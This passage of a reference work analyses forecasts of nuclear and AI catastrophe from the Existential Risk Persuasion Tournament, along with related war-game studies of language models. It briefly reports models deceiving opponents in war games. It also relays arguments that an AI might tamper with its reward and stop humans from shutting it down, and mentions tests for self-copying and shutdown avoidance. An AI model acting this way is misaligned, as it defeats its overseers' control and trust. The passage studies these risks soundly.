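Neither study compares the models with people in the same scenarios, so neither can show that AI would be more dangerous than the humans it advised. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did make that comparison in a US–China war game with no nuclear options, and Jensen and colleagues report that models there could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Multiple choice may also make models look more aggressive than they would be in practice. When Jensen's team added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it for 19% of the escalation answers. Only one of the 40 alternatives the models proposed, across all four subjects the test covered, involved nuclear weapons.

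These experiments support team 337's point about militaries that don't understand their own technology, though they don't give a probability of nuclear war. A buyer who saw only the Jensen results might conclude that GPT-5.2 almost never recommends using nuclear weapons, and would be badly surprised by how it behaved in Payne's games with deadlines.

### An AI acting on its own

Team 341's cyberweapon scenario has the least evidence, but parts of it are less far-fetched than they were in 2022. Kimball quotes a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that they "could be close to automating AI research", which would make self-improving systems a near-term prospect. The models in Payne's games also deceived their opponents without being told to. At middle and high levels of escalation, Claude's actions were more aggressive than its public signals at least 60% of the time.

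But the game let players bluff, and an AI that bluffs an opponent won't necessarily hide from its makers. Neither Payne's games nor Jensen's questions tested the hardest step in the scenario, which is getting from ordinary industrial control systems to nuclear weapons. The scenario also depends on a military deliberately training software to start a nuclear war. It is possible, but there is much better evidence for the arguments about AI as a tool.

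### First strikes, and AI that prevents wars

Team 342's uncertainty still looks reasonable. SIPRI warns that autonomous systems able to attack an enemy's nuclear forces may threaten its second-strike capability, meaning the weapons it could still use to retaliate after an attack. This matches the half of team 342's argument in which AI makes things worse.

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. Experts at a meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) also looked for ways AI tools could reduce nuclear danger. The most obvious way is better checking of warnings, which Agahi considers possible. These benefits are harder to demonstrate than the risks, but not necessarily smaller.

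Even if the effects balance in the end, they may not arrive together. Team 342 noted that defences against drones lag several years behind the drones. If AI made submarines easy to find in the 2030s, and better ways of hiding them restored the balance in the 2040s, then for about ten years each side would have reason to fear a disarming attack, even if AI had made little lasting difference to deterrence by 2100.

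## Why superforecasters and experts disagreed

Nuclear experts seem to have given higher forecasts than superforecasters mostly because they expected a nuclear war to be deadlier. Much of the dispute about AI was over how far to trust arguments for a danger with no precedent. That dispute probably explains little of the disagreement about nuclear weapons, because the nuclear experts' forecast was already double the superforecasters' for 2030, a date by which both groups thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely. The calculations below are this reference's own unless the text names a source.

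### Base rates

Forecasters often start from a *base rate*, the frequency of similar events in the past. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's nuclear summary, the most common base rate in the XPT was zero, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Other participants counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gives one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether the two bombings count separately. Some excluded the Second World War as an exception, which also gives zero. One team noted that these choices lead to estimates that "differ by an order of magnitude, or even more".

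The risk of a nuclear catastrophe can be above zero even though the base rate is zero. Some forecasters used the *rule of three* to estimate an upper limit on the annual risk. If the chance of a catastrophe is p each year, the chance of 77 years without one is (1 − p) to the 77th power. That falls to 5% when p is about 3.8%, so 77 years without a catastrophe would be quite surprising if the annual risk were higher. The rule of three gives nearly the same limit by dividing three by the number of years, which is 3/77 or 3.9%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

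This limit is very loose, since a risk of 3.9% a year would make a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 about 95% likely. Another standard method, Laplace's rule of succession, adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a catastrophe and one without. It gives a 1/79, or 1.3%, chance for the next year and a 50% chance by 2100. Both chances of a catastrophe by 2100 are far above the two groups' forecasts of 4% and 8%, so participants must have had other reasons for thinking one unlikely.

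Forecasters who counted one hostile use in 77 years would start from a base rate of 1.3% a year and then estimate how often a use would grow into a catastrophe. At that rate, the superforecasters' 4% implies that about one use in 25 would do so, and the nuclear experts' 8% implies about one in 12. Neither figure is obviously unreasonable, and we can't tell from history which is closer.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) casts doubt on whether even the 1945 bombings are a useful guide. Japan didn't know that nuclear weapons existed, so the United States could not have forced a surrender by threatening to use them. Since then, nuclear use has been even remotely plausible in only a handful of crises. That is too few for forecasters to improve as they normally do, by comparing many predictions with outcomes.

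### Near misses

One XPT team wrote that there were "a lot" of near misses, but Carnegie refers to a handful. They may be counting different things, since Carnegie means crises such as the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, while the forecasters also included false alarms.

Some forecasters listed the near misses and gave each one a probability of ending in nuclear conflict. The result depends almost entirely on those probabilities. Ten near misses with a 2% chance each imply an 18% chance that at least one would have led to war, while ten with a 10% chance each imply a 65% chance. The list is also uncertain, since some near misses may still be classified. A long list could even be reassuring, because somebody or something prevented a war each time.

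One team reported that members with higher forecasts gave more weight to Cold War near misses and to leaders' failings during them. So high and low forecasters probably did differ over the importance of near misses, but FRI's summary doesn't show whether experts took them more seriously than superforecasters did.

However, near misses can't explain why the nuclear gap was proportionally larger for extinction than for catastrophe. They affect estimates of how likely a war is, and a forecaster who thinks war is twice as likely should double both forecasts. The experts' forecast was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but more than seven times as high for extinction.

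### Nuclear winter

Many forecasters thought that killing a tenth of humanity would take either a large number of weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter. Some ruled out terrorists because they couldn't imagine a terrorist group getting hundreds of warheads. Extinction would be much harder to cause. A war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody has much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or an isolated Pacific island. A nuclear war would most plausibly kill people in such places by changing the climate.

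Participants disagreed sharply about whether a nuclear war would cause a catastrophic nuclear winter. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. Nuclear winter models depend on assumptions about the number, type, location and season of the explosions, and soot from volcanoes may be a poor guide to soot from burning cities. One team observed that most research on nuclear winter seems to come from people who have campaigned for arms control, but admitted that the frightening results might have turned researchers into campaigners.

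An invented example shows why a dispute about nuclear winter would affect extinction forecasts much more than catastrophe forecasts. Two forecasters agree that there is an 8% chance of a large nuclear war by 2100, and that half of such wars would kill a tenth of humanity even without a nuclear winter. They also agree that a severe nuclear winter would always kill at least a tenth of humanity and would cause extinction one time in ten. They disagree only about how likely a large war is to cause a severe winter.

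| | Sceptic | Believer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a large war causes a severe winter | 5% | 40% | 8 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 4.2% | 5.6% | 1.3 |
| Nuclear extinction by 2100 | 0.04% | 0.32% | 8 |

Suppose two forecasters agree on the chance of nuclear war, but one thinks it is eight times less likely to cause a nuclear winter. The sceptic's catastrophe forecast isn't much lower, because explosions and fires alone are enough for many of the catastrophes. Extinction requires a nuclear winter, so their extinction forecasts differ eightfold. In the tournament, the experts' forecast was 2 times the superforecasters' for nuclear catastrophe and 7.4 times for nuclear extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tentatively suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear conflict.

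Nuclear experts' probability that a nuclear catastrophe would end in extinction was 3.7 times that of superforecasters. For AI experts and an AI catastrophe, the ratio was only 1.4. A general readiness among experts to give high probabilities of extinction doesn't easily explain this difference. Something about nuclear war in particular probably made experts think it more lethal, and nuclear winter is the obvious candidate.

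The evidence on whether experts also expected more nuclear wars is mixed. The two groups nearly agreed on the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030. FRI also asked which country would be the first to use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed state or its ally by 2030. The median probability that no country would do so was 97.3% among superforecasters and 93.4% among nuclear experts, which implies risks of about 2.7% and 6.6%. The experts' estimate was almost twice the superforecasters' for Russia and more than four times theirs for India. Only four or five nuclear experts answered each question, so the difference is weak evidence. A modest disagreement about war and a large one about nuclear winter would fit the long-run forecasts well.

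The number of weapons doesn't explain the gap. Superforecasters expected slightly more warheads and more nuclear-armed countries than experts did, and still gave lower forecasts of catastrophe.

### The dispute about AI

One of several disputes in the AI rationales was about when advanced AI would arrive. Members of teams 337, 341 and 342 doubted that deep learning, the method behind current AI, would lead to AGI without another breakthrough. Team 341 added that governments, criminals and protesters would slow AI development by attacking AI systems, for example by corrupting their training data. Team 339 saw no clear signs of a slowdown, and some members of team 343 were impressed that the language model GPT-3 had learned simple arithmetic without being programmed to.

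The difference in when the two groups expected advanced AI to arrive can't explain much of the gap by itself. If advanced AI is equally dangerous every year after it arrives, the superforecasters' median date of 2060 leaves 40 dangerous years before 2100 and the experts' date of 2046 leaves 54. That would make the experts' forecast about 1.35 times the superforecasters', but it was 5.6 times as high. In the postmortem survey, when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was still six times the superforecasters'.

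Forecasters also disagreed about whether AI could kill so many people. Hadshar reports that team 344 pointed to the two million people living in the Sahara and to uncontacted tribes, which may number about 10,000 people, twice the threshold for extinction. Team 343 thought an AGI would have no more reason to hunt down remote tribes than to exterminate raccoons. On the other side, some members of team 338 expected AGI to develop technologies nobody has yet imagined, and team 341 noted that a single careless developer would be enough. The point about remote tribes is a good argument against extinction, but it has little bearing on whether a tenth of humanity could die, which is where most of the disagreement about AI was.

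Participants also disagreed about why an AI would want to harm anyone. Team 337 thought AI systems were unlikely to have "ill intent", would rather control people than destroy them, and could find more resources in space than on Earth. The main counterargument came from Team 341's AI expert, who argued that an AI trained to maximise a reward may find it easier to tamper with the reward than to do the task. It would expect humans to shut it down if they noticed, so it would have a reason to stop them. Team 338 suggested that harm could also be a side effect, as when an AI assigned to prevent corrosion removes oxygen from the atmosphere. An AI could therefore kill people without hating them, but these arguments depend on it pursuing one goal almost without limit, which a sceptic can reasonably doubt.

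These disagreements all involved the question of how far to trust a field with a poor record of prediction. Team 336 cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil's bold claims about AGI, and team 340 wrote that AI experts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism". Other forecasters thought the more recent errors had been to underestimate progress. Team 344 cited a tournament on the forecasting platform Hypermind in which forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks and overestimated it on the one benchmark related to safety.

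Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried more about AI than most, describes his experience in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023). He found that many superforecasters took recent progress for the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He found their skepticism understandable, because anyone following AI through the headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, and industries rarely switch quickly from overstating their progress to understating it. McCluskey guesses that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different expectations of how powerful AI would become this century.

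The Forecasting Research Institute has since found that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. This counts against the argument that AI progress was overhyped, but it doesn't settle whether powerful AI would kill people, which the two groups also disagreed about.

### Who joined

The explanations so far concern the arguments. Others concern the people who made them, and could apply to AI and nuclear weapons alike.

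About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. The attendees would have raised the experts' median the most if all of them gave forecasts above it. In that case, removing them would lower the median to the original 29th percentile. Among 30 AI experts, that is roughly the ninth-lowest forecast, while the published median lies between the 15th and 16th. Because the forecasts are so spread out, the change could be large. The true effect is presumably smaller, since some attendees will have given low forecasts.

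It isn't clear that leaving out the meetup-goers would make the forecast more accurate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Learning about AI safety may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about it. If learning causes the worry, the meetup-goers may have known something the others didn't.

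Effective altruism's effect on the nuclear forecasts is less obvious. The nuclear experts put the risk of extinction at 0.55%, while the superforecasters, few of whom had been to an effective altruism meetup, put it at 0.074%. The superforecasters were much closer to Toby Ord, whose book is influential in the movement and who put the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1%. Because of Ord's estimate, a reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement had expected the movement's influence to lower the experts' forecast.

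Another commenter suggested that personality matters more than membership of a movement. Superforecasters enter forecasting tournaments as a hobby, but it is unusual for an expert to spend months debating existential risk with strangers. Half the experts later dropped out, which suggests that many had second thoughts. Those who joined may have been unusually open to strange ideas, or more inclined to see the world as dangerous. That would raise their forecasts for every danger that involves judgement, including AI and nuclear war. The commenter proposed personality tests to check this guess.

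McCluskey instead complained that he noticed nobody among the experts with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. According to *Deep Analysis*, Claude's comparison of the paper's two versions, The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1* and *Evaluation 2* from the summer of 2024 also raised the choice of experts and the framing of the questions.

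### The estimates participants saw

People asked for a number tend to stay close to any number they have just seen, an effect called *anchoring*. A commenter on Hadshar's post found seven earlier estimates in the background material on AI risk that FRI gave participants. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The commenter suspected that the AI experts, whose median was 3%, had anchored on these figures, while superforecasters were better at resisting them and at noticing that most came from the same community.

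Anchoring is a weak explanation for the gap, because both groups saw the same list. It could explain the gap only if the list influenced experts more, which is plausible but unproven. Anchoring could also have narrowed the gap. One participant, who gave AI a 22% chance of causing extinction, thought others had treated Ord's 10% as the extreme opinion and been unwilling to go above it.

The nuclear questions also came with earlier estimates. Two of these estimates gave a 10% chance of a billion deaths from nuclear war in roughly the next century, and those for extinction or a similar outcome ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Both groups' medians fall near or within these figures, so anchoring may have affected the general level of the forecasts, but it doesn't explain why the experts' were higher.

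### Effort and the number of questions

McCluskey counted 59 questions, and the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central issues, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. The debate ran for nearly three months, but he thought it produced little after the first couple of weeks. Another participant, commenting under FRI's announcement, doubted that written comments were adequate for such a complicated subject and had wanted to set up calls.

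Superforecasters also stayed active longer than experts. They made up about 55% of those who answered the question on AI extinction, and 33 of the 40 who answered an optional question on the computing power used to train AI. McCluskey thinks their majority created mild peer pressure against the AI experts' position. If so, the published gap is smaller than it would have been with equal numbers of superforecasters and experts.

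Few participants changed their minds, so most of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts must have existed before the debate began. Poor discussion can explain why it lasted, but not where it came from.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Two people who reason well, trust each other's honesty and share their evidence should move towards agreement, with each counting the other's disagreement as evidence too. Karger and colleagues call the persistent disagreement puzzling if participants were "Bayesian agents", meaning people who adjust their beliefs to new evidence according to the rules of probability. Their explanation is that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is more plausible for questions on which people would never face the embarrassment of being wrong. They also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how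 worried others were about the long run.

McCluskey describes one change that fits this account. After the debate, AI experts' median estimate of the cost of the largest AI training run, which can be checked, fell from $10 billion to $180 million. Their forecasts of AI catastrophe also moved some way towards the superforecasters', but the gap never closed because the superforecasters were becoming more sceptical at the same time.

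People may also change their minds mainly when they hear something new. McCluskey raised his estimate of extinction from natural causes by 2100 from 0.01% to 2% after another participant pointed out that an alien invasion would count as a natural cause. Most of the arguments about AI and nuclear weapons were already familiar, and he rarely saw another team raise an important point that his own had missed. An expert who replied to his account remembered persuading quite a few people to take the risks more seriously, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions, but agreed that the overall change was small.

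A participant commenting under FRI's announcement attributed the disagreement to bias on both sides and to "tribal stubbornness" that team identities may have encouraged. The two sides had worked in separate teams during the second stage, which gave each side time to settle on a shared view.

### The follow-up study of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested some of these explanations in its 2023 follow-up, an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. According to FRI's summary, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, partly by video call. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, while the other two and everyone in the concerned group were domain experts. FRI found the concerned participants through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation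 that paid for the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that something other than the discussions had changed their forecasts.

| Possible reason for the disagreement | What the study found |
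|---|---|
| Low effort, weak participants or misunderstanding | Moderate evidence against |
| Different expectations for the years up to 2030 | One of the best questions would close about 5% of the gap |
| Different expectations for the longer run | Substantial evidence for, with no percentage |
| Different views of how the world works | Evidence for, with no percentage |

These participants worked hard and could summarise each other's arguments well, but they still didn't converge. Uneven effort and a long list of questions are therefore unlikely to be the main reason that the XPT's participants didn't converge either.

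To test the second explanation, participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their forecast of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Because they thought it so unlikely, the average effect on their forecast is only 1% of that 0.9-percentage-point rise, or 0.009 points. Between the median pair of participants, one of the best cruxes would be expected to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

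The two groups also wanted different evidence, so evidence that persuaded one would often not have persuaded the other. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about progress in making AI systems do what their developers intend, while the sceptics' best cruxes were about new lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power.

The two sides agreed more about the long run than one might expect. Both gave a chance of around 90% that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in population or wellbeing. They disagreed about the speed of change. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics'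 was 2450. This helps to explain why the arrival date of AGI accounts for so little of the gap in the XPT, since a sceptic can expect AGI this century and still expect humans to be in charge for hundreds of years afterwards.

The two groups' worldviews differed partly in their starting points. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments. A commenter on the study replied that the difference may not be a matter of taste, since sceptics can point to a history without AI disasters, while anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen.

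That is fair, but another commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good excuse for making them. He thought the failure to persuade capable forecasters was strong evidence against this argument. However, FRI chose people who already disagreed strongly, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if it had picked the superforecasters at random. The selection also explains why the groups' final medians differ by a factor of about 170, compared with about eight for AI extinction in the XPT. Reasoning wasn't the only influence on either side, since one highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

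### What this means for AI's share of nuclear risk

Several of these explanations would leave AI's share of nuclear risk unchanged. If experts expected severe nuclear winters, they would think every large nuclear war deadlier, whether or not AI started it. Two forecasters could disagree sevenfold about the risk of nuclear extinction and still agree that AI accounts for a tenth of it. General pessimism would also leave the share roughly unchanged, because it raises forecasts of both total nuclear risk and the part due to AI.

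Base rates and near misses affect how forecasters judge AI's role in nuclear risk. A forecast based only on the past 77 years makes no allowance for AI. Anyone who thinks the world was very lucky to avoid nuclear war during the Cold War has more reason to fear that AI will raise false alarms, and also more reason to hope that it will catch them.

The maximum possible overlap between the two risks depends on which experts took part. If effective altruism raised these experts' AI forecast but not their nuclear one, the maximum could be below 100% for a more typical group of experts.

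The disagreement about AI could also explain the disagreement about nuclear weapons. For example, both groups might have seen a 3.1% risk of nuclear catastrophe from wars that AI didn't cause, while experts thought AI-caused nuclear wars 5.6 times as likely as superforecasters did, the same ratio as for AI catastrophes in general. AI would then add about 0.9 percentage points to the superforecasters' forecast and 4.9 to the experts', giving their 2100 totals of 4% and 8%. AI would account for 22% of the superforecasters' total and 61% of the experts'.

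The forecasts for earlier dates make this unlikely. The next table shows the experts' annual hazard minus the superforecasters'. The first row uses nuclear experts and the second uses AI experts.

| Gap in annual hazard, in percentage points | 2022–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.053 |
| AI catastrophe | 0.040 | 0.203 | 0.125 |

The disagreement about AI is five times as large in forecasts for dates after 2030, while the disagreement about nuclear weapons is nearly unchanged. If the disagreement about AI were causing the one about nuclear weapons, the nuclear gap should have widened too. AI also cannot explain all of the nuclear gap in the 2030 forecasts. The two groups' forecasts of nuclear catastrophe by 2030 differ by 0.5 percentage points, which is more than the 0.35% chance that AI experts gave to AI catastrophes of every kind.

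A steady disagreement about how often nuclear wars happen and how many people they kill fits the numbers. The nuclear experts could instead have expected some other danger, such as the war in Ukraine, to fade at the same rate as the danger from AI grew, but that would be a coincidence. The 13 nuclear experts may also have held quite different views on AI from the AI experts, and a different 13 might have produced a different pattern.

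## How the forecasters have done since 2022

Superforecasters and experts have been about equally accurate on the XPT questions resolved so far. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The nuclear questions turned out roughly as everyone expected. The AI results are a good reason to expect advanced AI sooner than most participants did, but they don't show whether the technology will make nuclear war more likely. The calculations below are this reference's own unless a source is given.

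### The 2025 accuracy study

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The institute compared superforecasters, experts answering questions in their own field, and educated members of the public.

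According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no judgement: predicting that nothing will change, and predicting that the current trend will continue. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A forecaster who always rules out nuclear war will be right in every year without one, so the success of the no-change rule is no reason to think the risk is zero.

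Group medians did better than individuals by roughly one standard deviation, which gives some support to FRI's practice of reporting medians, at least for short-run questions. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend.

### AI progress

The participants' least accurate forecasts were about AI. They had forecast language models' scores on three tests: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. They had also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

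| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts | Experts' divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

An event with a 9% chance should happen about one time in 11, so a single miss like this wouldn't mean much, but all four outcomes happened. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and one in 500 by the experts'. They aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models probably led to all of them. It is safer to treat them as something like one large surprise, to which superforecasters gave about a 10% chance and experts about 25%.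 That is moderate evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, though both groups underestimated it.

Forecasts of AI spending went wrong even sooner. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the participants' answers with estimates from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI. For the most expensive AI training run in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million and the experts' forecast was $60 million. Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Superforecasters expected this spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* adds that the amount of computing a dollar buys was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range when the post appeared.

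These inputs greatly affect predictions of when AI will transform the economy. When FRI ran Epoch's model with Epoch's figures, the median date for transformative AI was 2036, compared with 2052 using the experts' figures and 2065 using the superforecasters'. The model could be wrong about what transformative AI requires, so 2036 isn't a reliable date, but a forecaster who relied on the model and got the spending wrong could be off by decades.

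### Climate technology

The experts' advantage on AI didn't make them more accurate overall, perhaps because they overestimated progress in climate technology even more than superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

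The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They were closer to the truth on AI but further from it on climate technology, so the superforecasters' tendency to expect slow change isn't a flaw in general.

### The nuclear questions

Three nuclear questions had a deadline at the end of 2024. The forecasts in the next table are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. The warhead and country counts are from Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2025 in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. FRI may have used slightly different counts for scoring.

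| By the end of 2024 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts | Experts in other fields | Generalists in existential risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 1.5% | 2% | 2.1% | 3.3% | Didn't happen |
| Warheads in military inventories | 12,700 | 9,949 | 12,160 | 12,500 | 12,241 or 9,614 |
| Countries with nuclear warheads | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The warhead question has two possible answers because its wording refers to both "total nuclear warheads" and "military inventories". The world had 12,241 warheads, of which 9,614 were in military stockpiles and available for use. Most of the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. If retired warheads count, the superforecasters' forecast was about 4% too high and that of the experts in other fields was within 1%. If they don't count, the superforecasters' forecast was 32% too high, and the nuclear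 experts' forecast of 9,949 was the closest, at about 3% too high. But the nuclear experts' figure came from a single person, who was probably counting only usable warheads while most other participants counted all of them.

The question about deadly use matters most for nuclear risk, but its outcome is almost useless for deciding who was right. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the superforecasters' 1.5% and the generalists' 3.3% equally likely to be correct. Since no such attack happened, they should now give the superforecasters a 50.5% chance of being right. For a nuclear catastrophe by 2030, superforecasters gave 0.5% and nuclear experts 1%. If none happens, someone who started evenly split between those two forecasts should move only to about 50.1% in favor of the superforecasters. Scoring the forecasts would therefore settle this disagreement only after a very long time or a catastrophe.

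### What is still open

The nuclear questions due to resolve in 2030 include these:

| By the end of 2030 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 4% | 4.5% | None |
| Warheads in military inventories | 12,900 | 10,390 | 12,241 or 9,614 |
| Countries with nuclear warheads | 10 | 10 | 9 |

As of December 2026, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The scenario that XPT participants mentioned most, a Russian nuclear attack because of the war in Ukraine, hasn't happened. In a public forecasting question on Good Judgment Open, the crowd's final forecast was a 1% chance that Russia or Belarus would detonate a nuclear device outside the two countries before 1 September 2025. The question resolved "No". India and Pakistan also fought in 2025 without using their nuclear weapons. This could mean that countries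 are very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, or that nuclear-armed countries are more willing to fight each other than people thought.

If the risk the superforecasters predicted is spread evenly over 2025 to 2030, their forecasts imply about a 1.7% chance of a deadly nuclear attack in the remaining four years. This is less than half of the original 4%, mostly because more than half of the time has passed. The 1.7% figure doesn't account for anything that has changed since 2022.

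The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, signed in 2010, expired in February 2026. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) argues that mutual limits had made relations between the two countries more stable and nuclear conflict less likely. If that is right, the risk for the rest of the decade is higher than it would have been with a treaty. However, the organisation campaigns for arms control, and the effect is hard to quantify. Participants in 2022 also knew when the treaty would end, so some may already have allowed for it.

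The warhead forecasts will come true only if stockpiles grow considerably. The world total would have to rise by about 660 to reach the superforecasters' 12,900. On the narrower count, usable warheads would have to rise by about 780 to reach the nuclear expert's 10,390. That is roughly 130 a year, compared with a rise of about 29 in 2024. SIPRI expects the world total to start rising after its long decline, because countries are dismantling old warheads more slowly and deploying new ones faster. It also expected the United States and Russia to put more warheads on their long-range missiles after the treaty ended unless they agreed on new limits. Moving warheads from storage onto missiles wouldn't change the total, however, so deployments could become more dangerous while the answer to this question stayed almost the same.

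A forecast of ten nuclear-armed countries requires one more country to build a weapon by 2030. Jensen and colleagues still counted nine in 2026.

One open question on AI is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median probabilities of 1% from superforecasters, 3% from all experts and 9% from AI experts, of whom only five answered. The superforecasters' 1% looks too low, given how badly the groups underestimated AI over the first three years. But AI could pass most tests of ability without Bostrom agreeing that it is AGI. Other questions for 2030 would measure AI's economic effects more directly, through the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work and the size of the American software industry.

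### Accuracy and views of long-run risk

Forecasting Research Institute researchers ranked participants by short-run accuracy, divided them into four equal groups and compared the groups' forecasts of long-run risk. If the most accurate participants had all given low forecasts for 2100, or all given high ones, that would have been a reason to prefer their view. The researchers found no consistent relationship. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

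Skill may still matter for long-run forecasts. The scores cover only 38 questions, most of them about slow trends and unlikely events, so they may be too noisy to identify the best forecasters. They also combine subjects, which could hide a relationship between skill and long-run forecasts in one subject. As groups, the AI experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI tests and also gave higher forecasts of AI catastrophe. But the groups differ in many other ways, and being good at judging how fast AI is improving doesn't necessarily make someone good at judging whether it will kill people.

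There is little evidence from outside the tournament. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 on whether national borders would change and which countries would have nuclear weapons. Nobody could score all of them until 2022. The researchers chose these subjects to give the forecasters a "sporting chance", since borders and nuclear status change slowly and rarely, for known reasons. Forecasting how many countries will have nuclear weapons in 2050 is a similar task. Nuclear catastrophe and advanced AI have no precedent, so success in forecasting borders and proliferation wouldn't tell us much about how well people can forecast either.

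### The best reciprocal scorers

FRI also measures skill by how well participants predicted other people's forecasts, which doesn't require waiting for outcomes. Hadshar compares the AI forecasts of the top fifth of scorers in each group with those of the whole group.

| AI risk | All superforecasters (88) | Top superforecasters (16) | All AI experts (30 for catastrophe, 29 for extinction) | Top AI experts (5) |
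|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.35% | 0.03% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.46% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.0003% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The top scorers gave lower forecasts in every row except one, where the superforecasters' figure was already one in a million. The top experts and top superforecasters also agreed much more closely than the full groups did. For AI catastrophe by 2100, the top experts' forecast was 1.6 times the top superforecasters', compared with 5.6 times for the full groups.

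These figures cover only AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement reports the same tendency for every risk.

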